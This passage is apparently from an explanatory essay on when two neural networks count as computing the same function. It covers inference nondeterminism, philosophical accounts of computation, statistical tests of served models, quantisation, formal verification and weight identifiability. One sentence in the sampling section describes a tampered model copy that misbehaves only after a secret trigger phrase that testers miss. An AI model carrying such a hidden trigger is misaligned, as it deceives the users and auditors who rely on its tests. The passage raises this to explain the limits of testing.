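A language model can also take inputs other than token strings. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, and its later layers would accept any other list. If we count those lists as inputs, the domain is again a set of real or floating-point vectors, almost none of which correspond to a token. Two networks that agree on all token strings may still disagree on these vectors, just as two that agree up to 10 may disagree at 12.

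### One prompt, many outputs

So far we have assumed that each input has one output. In practice, a language model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), where the software always picks the token with the highest score.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4 = 8, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition affects the result, and a language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer.

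Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes varying answers from language models to changes in batch size. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. For these models, the paper rejects the common explanation that answers vary because a graphics chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. On the usual software, the same set of requests gives exactly the same result every time.

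Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large model from the Qwen family. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

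The number format also affects a network's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which divide their bits differently between significant digits and exponent. Repeated runs within one format were identical to the last bit, but across six models and three sets of test questions, between 49% and 100% of prompts got different text in the two formats. The same trained weights therefore define two different functions from prompts to text, one for each format.

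The measurements fit the earlier condition about the lead of the top answer. On 100 mathematics questions, 59 answers differed between the formats. Where these answers first differed, the median gap between the two highest scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases BF16 had rounded the two scores to a tie. For answers that did not differ, the median gap was about 5.9. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

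Du and colleagues also recalculated the final scores in a more precise 32-bit format whenever the gap fell below 0.001. This affected about 1% of tokens and raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip, but the benefit disappeared when eight or more prompts shared a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Greedy answers varied between them, but using 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation in the top token's probability. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces changed tokens to near-ties, and warns that the effect can be large enough to invalidate comparisons on standard tests.

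How much this matters depends on the standard of agreement. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one small Qwen model produced identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems. Yet the two versions of its program both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6% of them. The model solves about half the problems, so this agreement includes many cases where both versions passed. On 19% of school mathematics questions, though, changing the format changed whether the same model's final answer was correct. Requiring identical text would therefore often count a model as different from itself, and comparing final answers sometimes would too.

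A model that runs on a server can give different outputs for the same prompt, depending on the batch, the chip and the number format, so we have to choose how to define its input-output function. We could use the outputs that exact arithmetic would give. This is what a mathematician means by the network's function, but nobody has ever run the model that way. We could instead count the batch, chip and number format as part of the input, which restores a single output for each input but greatly enlarges the domain. Or we could take the user's position and assign each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Two models then agree on a prompt if their distributions match, and checking this requires sending the prompt many times.

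### How to group and label the states

All four standards also assume that we know which physical states count as which inputs and outputs. Shagrir's two-level gate computes OR or AND depending on which voltage means true. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), he also describes a device with three voltage levels, for which higher voltage means true on both readings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

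To treat it as a logic gate, we have to map the three levels to 0 and 1. We can count only high as 1, or both medium and high. The table leaves out rows that only swap the inputs.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only high is 1 | Medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
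| medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device is an AND gate if only high counts as 1, and an OR gate if medium counts as 1 as well. Shagrir combines it with a similar three-level device to make a circuit that adds two binary digits under one grouping and is a pair of OR gates under the other.

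*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, separates the choice of how to group physical states from the choice of what each group stands for. Which function the three-level device computes depends on how we group its states. For the older two-level gate, it depends on what the groups stand for, since the voltages stay in the same two groups and only "true" and "false" are swapped. Changing what states stand for can also change which arithmetic operation a machine computes. Suppose a machine adds, so that 2 and 3 give 5. If we read every number *x* as standing for 2ˣ, the same run takes 4 and 8 and gives 32, so the machine multiplies. Slide rules work on this principle, since the user multiplies numbers by adding the lengths that stand for them.

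Philosophers disagree about whether one of these descriptions is the right one. David Chalmers accepts that some systems perform several computations at once and doesn't consider this a serious problem. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst choose the most detailed description, which for Shagrir's device is the three-level table. Piccinini thinks the answer depends on how the device interacts with its immediate surroundings, and others think it depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Shagrir thinks the device implements both gates but usually computes only one, and that what its states represent determines which. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* accepts that outside facts matter but argues that they are causal facts about how voltages affect what the system does, not facts about what the voltages represent.

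*In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir, 2018) argues that choosing the most detailed description might undermine the idea that two systems can be computationally equivalent. An ordinary two-level AND gate and the three-level device would then never compute the same thing, even if an engineer could swap one for the other in a circuit without changing anything that matters to its users.

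People who compare neural networks often choose which outputs to count as the same. Suppose two spam filters give an email scores of 0.6 and 0.8. They agree if anything above 0.5 counts as spam, and disagree if the threshold is 0.7. When McCoy and colleagues tested their BERT copies on HANS, they merged the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", because the copies had three possible labels and HANS has only two. Merging labels can never lower agreement, because labels that were equal stay equal. The 93.1% agreement on MNLI, which used all three labels, would have been at least as high with two.

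### A finite machine and an infinite function

Even after we settle the labels, the number format and the batch, a machine handles only finitely many inputs, while functions such as addition and multiplication have infinitely many. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that nothing in a physical machine settles which infinite function it computes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. Kripke was attacking functionalism, the view that mental states, like steps in a program, are defined by their causal roles.

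Kripke points out that no machine with a fixed amount of memory can return the product of every pair of numbers, which is the obvious test of whether a machine multiplies. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. Multiplication needs memory that grows with the length of the numbers, because later digits of the answer depend on all the earlier digits of both numbers.

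If we instead treat the machine as an imperfect copy of an ideal one with unlimited memory, many ideal machines would fit. For example, one might multiply, while another might compute Kripke's alternative to multiplication, which Burgess calls nultiplication. Nultiplication gives the product if the inputs are below some number N, larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and zero otherwise. Every product that anyone has ever calculated, or ever will, fits both functions.

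Kripke argues that we can't establish that a machine multiplies by saying it would go on giving products if it didn't run out of memory or break down. A machine breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so we need to know which program it is supposed to follow before we can tell a breakdown from normal operation. If the program is for nultiplication, the machine is malfunctioning when it gives a product above N instead of zero. The physics of the machine doesn't determine which program it is supposed to follow.

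For an ordinary calculator, the designers' intentions determine which function it computes. Kripke accepts this but points out that it wouldn't help with a machine that fell from the sky, or with a brain. Another proposal is to choose the simplest function that roughly fits the machine's answers. Kripke objects that nobody has worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting, which raises the same doubt.

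Followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that some distinctions are objectively more natural than others, and that a machine or speaker whose behaviour roughly fits both functions computes the more natural one. Burgess compares this idea to a crystal that splits along its own planes even if the jeweller's taps are imprecise, but he doesn't believe it. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, gives a less metaphysical argument that the usual definition of computing a function, applied to physical systems, survives Kripke's objection without becoming circular.

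At least some questions are easier to answer about an artificial network than about a brain. Engineers have a file with the network's weights and intend the chip to carry out the arithmetic that the file specifies, so any departure from that arithmetic counts as an error. The design reply therefore settles the network's outputs on every input that fits, including inputs that nobody will ever try. For example, it settles network C's output at x = 12, even if all the users stay below 10.

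A network's outputs on every input it can take don't settle whether it computes addition. Suppose a language model with GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens gives the right sum for every pair of numbers that fits, and each digit takes up one token. Two 600-digit numbers don't fit. The model's outputs therefore match addition, but they also match a function that gives zero when both numbers have at least 600 digits and the sum otherwise. The designers may have hoped for addition, but nobody wrote a procedure for adding into the weights, so their intentions don't show which function the model would follow if it had more room. The outputs alone give no reason to prefer addition, but the model's algorithm could. If someone showed that the model adds digit by digit and carries, that would favor addition, because the same steps would also work on longer numbers.

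## How can agreement between two networks be tested or proved?

Researchers can test two networks on a sample of inputs, or try to prove that they agree on every input in some region. Sampling works for networks of any size, including those that run on another company's server, but it can easily miss rare disagreements. A proof rules out any disagreement in its region, but existing proof methods only work for small networks and small regions.

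### What a sample without disagreements shows

Suppose we run both networks on *n* inputs drawn independently from a distribution and find no disagreement. If the networks disagree on a share *p* of the distribution, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It equals 5% when *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher rate of disagreement would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 inputs the bound is 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million inputs. A single disagreement among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

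The draws have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are closer to 30 draws than to 3,000.

The bound also holds only for the distribution we sampled. Networks A and C agree on every input up to 10, so a sample from [−10, 10] will never include a disagreement, but they disagree on 17% of [0, 12].

An input that comes up once in a billion draws from the tested distribution has only about a 1 in 333,000 chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. This matters little if users also send inputs at random from that distribution, but a person who knows the input can send it every time. For example, someone could tamper with a copy of a model so that it misbehaves only after a secret phrase that no tester would think of. The copy would pass the test and the 0.1% bound would be correct, but the bound would not protect against anyone who knew the phrase.

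### Is a company serving the model it advertises?

The 3/*n* bound assumes that each input has one output. Language models usually pick tokens at random, so we have to compare distributions over answers instead. Companies that sell access to openly published models, such as Meta's Llama models, can save money by quantising them (storing their weights with fewer bits). Customers see only the answers, so they have a practical reason to make this comparison.

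*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample statistical test to check for agreement. The tester chooses some prompts and collects answers to them from a model's published weights and from a company's server. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, both sources give each possible answer with the same probability.

The test statistic estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If S(P, Q) is the average similarity between an answer from P and an answer from Q to the same prompt, then

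MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2S(P, Q).

Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose P answers a prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and Q does so 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two answers from P match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, two from Q with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if P and Q were the same. To find out how large a value chance alone can produce, the tester repeatedly draws both samples from P and recalculates the statistic.

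This measure can miss real differences, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If P always answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and Q always answers "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, all three averages are 1 and the MMD is zero, although P and Q never give the same answer. Counting only identical answers would reveal the difference, but that test needs far more samples because long answers almost never repeat exactly.

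In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect further training on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles, so training on one kind of input had changed the outputs on another.

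Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A failed test is evidence of a difference but doesn't identify the cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also choose their own temperature, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. A fair null hypothesis therefore has to include every legitimate way of serving the model. A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that some outputs differed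 from the official ones, but it warns that a pass doesn't prove the models are the same, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

A dishonest seller could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes. The paper proposes a test that outperformed MMD with the same number of requests, including when the seller used a cheaper model for only some of them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. With 250 requests per test, even the hardest substitution to detect gave an average *p*-value of about 0.005. However, the substitute model answered every request in these tests. If a seller replaced the model for 1% of requests, only two or three of the 250 answers would come from the wrong model.

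### Quantised models that score the same

Quantisation can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy, even though companies often defend it by showing that accuracy on standard tests barely changes. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation makes 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the model still scores 70%, but at least 6% of its answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measures such changes, which it calls flips.

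The paper found that often no more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose and only one way to correct a wrong one. The model's first choice tends to have a larger lead over its second when it is right, so right answers change less often. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) likewise found that most of the changed answers were ones the model was uncertain about.

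Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found in *BEFORE THE FLIP* that, in one test of questions about images, 4-bit quantisation hardly affected accuracy and changed 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%). The scores behind the answers still shifted towards those the model gives when averaged image data replaces the picture, so quantisation may weaken a model's use of the picture before any answer changes.

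The flip rate also falls slowly as quantisation improves. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares flips with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On five collections of text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the divergence, with average exponents between 0.48 and 0.53. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 would therefore reduce flips only by a factor of about 10.

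Batch size and chip type also change answers, so some flips would happen without quantisation. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those that restarts and changes of software or batch cause.

### Turning agreement into a set of constraints

We can prove agreement on a whole region by considering cases, because each ReLU neuron either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. Once we fix the case for every neuron, both networks are linear functions of the input, and the claim that their outputs differ by more than *t* becomes a linear inequality. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this idea to reduce questions about a ReLU network to linear programs, which computers solve quickly.

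To check two networks, a program called a verifier combines the constraints for both, using the same input *x*, with the limits of the region and the condition that the outputs differ by more than *t*. It then searches for a solution. Any solution is an input on which the networks disagree by more than *t*. If no combination of cases has a solution, the networks agree within *t* on the whole region.

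Networks A and C have five neurons between them, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. On the region [−10, 12], only three of these cover more than a single point: *x* below 0, *x* between 0 and 10, and *x* above 10. The outputs are identical in the first two and differ by 5(*x* − 10) in the third. This difference is more than 1 when *x* is above 10.2, so a verifier with *t* = 1 might return *x* = 11. If the region stopped at 10.2, the verifier would find no solution, which would prove that the outputs never differ by more than 1 on that region.

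Each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Two networks with 300 neurons each together have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by first calculating a range for each neuron's sum. If the sum stays between 2 and 5 throughout the region, the verifier can ignore the case where the neuron outputs 0.

### Following the difference through both networks

Calculating each network's output range separately makes the difference between the networks look much larger than it is. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 2.1*x* and 2*x* for *x* between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. But both functions receive the same *x*, so the real difference is 0.1*x*, which never exceeds 0.1.

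This error grows from layer to layer. Paulsen and colleagues tested two existing verifiers on a pair of identical networks. One timed out after several hours, and the other could not prove that the networks agreed. ReluDiff proved agreement in less than a second.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracks the difference directly, an approach called differential verification. If two paired neurons output *a* and *a*′, and the next layer multiplies these by weights *w* and *w*′, the new difference is

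*w*′*a*′ − *wa* = *w*′(*a*′ − *a*) + (*w*′ − *w*)*a*.

Both terms are small when the earlier difference and the change in the weight are small, and both are zero for identical networks. If the final bound is still too wide, ReluDiff tests some inputs to look for a real disagreement. If it finds none, it splits the region in two along the input that most affects the difference and repeats the analysis on each half.

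Paulsen and colleagues compared networks with 32-bit weights to copies with the weights cut to 16 bits. The table shows results for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and for one that uses a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. Each row covers 100 problems, with a 30-minute limit for each.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Region around each test input | Proved | Total time |
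|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 300 | every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 1,024 | every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 100 | 78 seconds |
| Digits | 4,096 | every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 22 | 39 hours |
| Digits | 4,096 | 3 pixels may take any value | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Activities | 500 | every input may change by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 100 | 29 seconds |

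"ReluDiff: Differential Verification of Deep Neural Networks" also tested networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, which have 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. For one region of inputs, ReluDiff proved agreement for all 42 networks in under 50 seconds, whereas an older verifier called ReluVal needed more than six hours and proved 34. Across all experiments, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413.

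The digit images have 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. Changing each pixel of one image by up to 3 grey levels gives at least 10⁴⁷⁰ possible images, too many for any sample to cover, but they all look almost the same to a person. The proofs also allowed the target digit's score to differ by up to 1, on a scale that typically ran from −10 to 10, so they don't guarantee that both networks choose the same digit.

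Differential verification works best on a network and a slightly altered copy. Two separately trained networks might give the same outputs, but there is usually no reason for the seventh neuron in one to match the seventh in the other, so tracking neuron-by-neuron differences helps little.

### Later verifiers and weaker guarantees

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened ReluDiff's bounds, and *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes DiffRNN, which extends the approach to recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) with similar structures. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tracks which uncertainties the two networks share. On digit networks, VeryDiff proved agreement for 457 problems, compared with 410 for NeuroDiff, and was typically 4.5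 times faster on problems that both tools solved. On the collision networks, it was typically 43 times faster.

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two classifiers doesn't help to prove that they always have the same top answer. They also argue that such a proof is usually impossible for large regions of inputs, because pruning a network (removing some of its neurons or connections) almost always changes some answers. They propose requiring the same top answer only where the original network's confidence meets a threshold. At 90% confidence, the top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If no score differs by more than 1 between the networks, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the top answer stays the same. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved this property for 77 problems, while the best general-purpose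 verifier proved it for 18.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the guarantee differently, by certifying that two networks agree within a tolerance on at least a chosen share of a region, measured by volume. This distinguishes a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, when both would fail a check that requires agreement on every input. But the certified share can be far below the real one. In the paper's one-dimensional example, SimCert's method guarantees 23.6% agreement and an older method 13.9%, while a direct calculation from the same bounds gives at least 77.8%. As with sampling, the inputs left out could also be the ones an attacker would choose.

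Current verifiers can't handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead bound the error of simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a model. Their bounds cover variations of a sentence, such as replacing words with synonyms, but apply to each layer separately because verifiers can't track these variations through all the layers. For GPT-2, the error bounds grew in later layers. Attacks that searched for inputs with large errors also found larger errors there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growth.

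### How hard the problem is in general

Theorems suggest that better engineering won't produce a verifier that is fast in every case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks differ by at least *t* anywhere in a shared input region is NP-complete. A proposed disagreement is therefore quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete, where coNP is the counterpart of NP for proofs of absence. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks give the same top answer throughout a region with flat sides is also coNP-complete.

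The difficulty of deciding whether two ReLU networks agree exactly on all real inputs depends on how many hidden layers they have. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers of two or more, but that a fast algorithm exists for one hidden layer. The algorithm subtracts one network from the other and checks whether the difference is linear. If it is, the algorithm only has to check whether the difference is zero at *n* + 1 suitable points, where *n* is the number of inputs.

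We can apply this to networks A and B because B's direct connection only adds a linear term. Their difference is ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*. At zero, the slope of the first term rises by 1 and that of the second falls by 1, so the bends cancel and the difference is linear. It is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so it is 0 everywhere.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test for networks with two hidden layers, provided that the layers' widths meet a restriction and the weights have no special coincidences. All these results concern the hardest cases, so they don't conflict with ReluDiff's average of less than a second per problem on networks with 1,024 neurons.

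No algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they agree on inputs of any length. The proof assumes exact arithmetic with no limit on the number of digits. Under that assumption, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any computer program. Their networks can store a stack of any number of bits in a single number *s*. An empty stack is 0, and adding a bit *b* changes *s* to (*s* + 2*b* + 1)/4. Adding 1 to an empty stack gives 3/4, and then adding 0 gives 7/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4*s* − 2 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. For 7/16, this gives 0. Two such stacks can serve as a computer's memory.

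No algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they agree on inputs of every length. For any program, one can build a recurrent network that simulates one step of the program for each item it reads, and outputs 1 if the program has stopped and 0 otherwise. This network agrees with a network that always outputs 0 exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could compare any two recurrent networks could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

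Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved a similar result in 2024 for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They considered transformers that read a whole input of any length, calculate with unlimited precision, and can put all their attention on a single position. No algorithm can always decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, so no algorithm can always decide whether it agrees with a network that rejects every input.

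Neither theorem applies to a network on an actual computer. The stack in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction uses two binary digits per stored bit, so a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold about 12 stored bits. A recurrent network that carries 1,000 such numbers from step to step has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ states, so an algorithm could in principle compare two such networks completely. The same is true of GPT-2, which has a finite number of possible inputs, though far too many to compare one by one.

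## Does agreement on every input fix what happens inside?

Two networks that agree on every real input may still work differently, as networks A and B do when they compute |x|. But A and B also have different architectures, since only B has a direct connection from its input to its output. A network's architecture is its arrangement of layers, neurons and connections, together with its activation function. If we allow only A's architecture, we have hardly any choice in how to compute |x|. The weighted sum of two ReLU neurons bends wherever one of them switches on or off. The graph of |x| bends only at zero and slopes on both sides, so both neurons must switch at zero, with one active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. We can still choose which neuron comes first and how to divide each slope between the weights before and after the neuron.

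Mathematicians have proved similar results for much larger networks. In many architectures, a network's input-output function can determine its weights almost completely, but only if outputs match exactly. Approximate agreement determines much less, and a network with a different kind of architecture can compute the same function without sharing any of the steps.

### Changes that never affect the output

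We can swap two neurons in the same hidden layer if we move all their weights with them. The next layer then adds the same numbers in a different order.

Other changes depend on the activation function. Many older networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Because of this symmetry, we can flip the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it without changing the network's output. For example, 3tanh(2x + 1) equals −3tanh(−2x − 1) for every x.

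We can't flip the signs of a ReLU neuron's weights without changing the network's function, but we can rescale them. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = cReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c. With c = 3, the term 6ReLU(x − 2) becomes 2ReLU(3x − 6). When x = 5, the neuron outputs 3 in the first version and 9 in the second, but both terms equal 18.

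A tanh network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons has 10! orderings of its neurons and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion weight settings give the same function. The weight files of two such networks could look unrelated, but few people would say the networks run different algorithms.

### What the outputs of a tanh network reveal

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that swaps and sign flips are the only possible changes for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for networks that add terms of the form *a*tanh(*b*x + *c*) and a constant. Such a network has a redundant neuron in four cases:

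- a neuron has *a* = 0, so it contributes nothing
- a neuron has *b* = 0, so it only contributes a constant
- two neurons have the same *b* and *c*, so one could do the work of both
- two neurons have opposite *b* and *c*, so they would match after a sign flip

A network that avoids all four is minimal, meaning that no network of this kind with fewer hidden neurons has the same extension.

Redundant neurons allow much more freedom in the weights. If two neurons both compute tanh(2x + 1), and their outgoing weights are 1 and 2, only the sum of those weights, 3, affects the output. Weights of 100 and −97 would give the same output, but switching off the first neuron would then change the output by 100 times as much.

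Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have a redundancy with probability zero. Farrugia-Roberts points out that training doesn't draw weights this way, and may favour redundant networks because they amount to simpler solutions. The paper gives a procedure that also works for redundant networks. It merges or zeroes out redundant neurons, flips signs to make the remaining incoming weights positive, and sorts the neurons. Two networks of the same size agree on every real input exactly when the procedure turns them into the same list of weights, so checking for agreement doesn't require searching for an input on which they differ.

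Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended uniqueness to tanh networks with any number of layers. Under his theorem's conditions, the input-output function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, so two networks that meet them can't compute the same function with different depths. Every weight must be nonzero, and the biases within a layer must be nonzero and differ in absolute value. The ratio of the weights from one neuron to any two neurons in the next layer must also not equal a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the next layer's width.

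Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They use tanh(z/2), which is finite for every real number but becomes infinite at the odd multiples of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight *w* and bias *b* therefore becomes infinite at a row of evenly spaced complex inputs. The spacing is 2πi/*w*, so we can find *w* from it, up to sign, and then find *b* from the row's position. Near each of these points, the neuron sends arbitrarily large values to the second layer, and this makes every second-layer neuron become infinite at infinitely many points crowded around the first-layer point. Third-layer points crowd around the second-layer points in the same way. We can count the levels of crowding to find the depth, and then work out the weights layer by layer.

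The conditions hold for almost all weights in the mathematical sense, but Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) remark in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* that practitioners would hardly call them typical, because they require every connection to be present and every bias to be nonzero. The condition on ratios is also a problem for weights stored on a computer. A 32-bit floating-point number is a whole number below 2²⁴ multiplied by a power of two, so dividing one weight by another in the right order gives a fraction with a denominator below 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. For a layer of 410 neurons, the condition excludes fractions with denominators up to 16,810,000. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any network with 32-bit weights and a hidden layer of 410 or more neurons, though another theorem might still show that its weights are unique.

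### What the outputs of a ReLU network reveal

The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at folds, and each fold marks a place where a neuron switches on or off. If the network has two inputs, first-layer neurons switch along straight lines across the plane, while second-layer neurons switch along lines that can bend where they cross a first-layer fold. With enough crossings, we can tell from the outputs alone which fold belongs to which layer. We can then use the position of a fold to work out the neuron's weights and bias up to rescaling.

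Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this idea for networks with a single output, no layer wider than the one before it, and at least two neurons in every layer before the output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network such that any other network with the same architecture and outputs, apart from certain degenerate cases, must have the same weights up to swaps and rescaling. The outputs only have to match on a bounded open region. The theorem guarantees only that at least one such network exists for each architecture.

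Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, found many more networks whose function determines their weights up to swapping and rescaling neurons. In any architecture where no layer is narrower than the input, these networks have positive measure, so weights drawn at random can produce one. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, relaxed the width condition, proving that some open set of weight settings has this property whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Their result holds even when the comparison includes degenerate networks.

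Other ReLU networks have hidden symmetries, which are ways to change the weights without changing the function that go beyond swaps and rescaling. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer has one neuron that computes

ReLU(ReLU(−x) − *k*ReLU(x)).

If x is positive, the sum inside the outer ReLU is negative or zero for any *k* ≥ 0, so the output is 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and *k* has no effect. Two networks with this architecture, one with *k* = 0.1 and the other with *k* = 1, therefore give the same output for every real number, but an intervention can distinguish them. On the input −3, both return 3. If we force ReLU(x) to output 5, the first network returns 2.5 and the second returns 0.

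Grigsby and colleagues list this among several ways in which hidden symmetries arise. Another is a neuron that never switches on, whose weights we can change slightly without changing the function. Their estimates suggest that, in networks with random starting weights, hidden symmetries become more common with depth and less common as the input and the layers get wider together. Hidden symmetries can also occur without spare neurons. Grillo and Montúfar constructed ReLU networks where no neuron can be removed without changing the function, yet the weights can vary continuously while the function stays the same. Sussmann's link between having no spare neurons and having unique weights therefore fails for deep ReLU networks.

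A slightly different activation function allows networks of any depth to have the same extension. Vlačić and Bölcskei consider the clipped ReLU, ρ(z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. For every real z,

ρ(z) − ½ρ(2z) − ½ρ(2z − 1) = 0.

At z = 0.7, for example, this is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0. If we attach these three neurons to the end of any network with one output, the result is zero for every input. One such network might recognise faces and another judge chess positions before the last three neurons cancel the result.

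### From one region to everywhere

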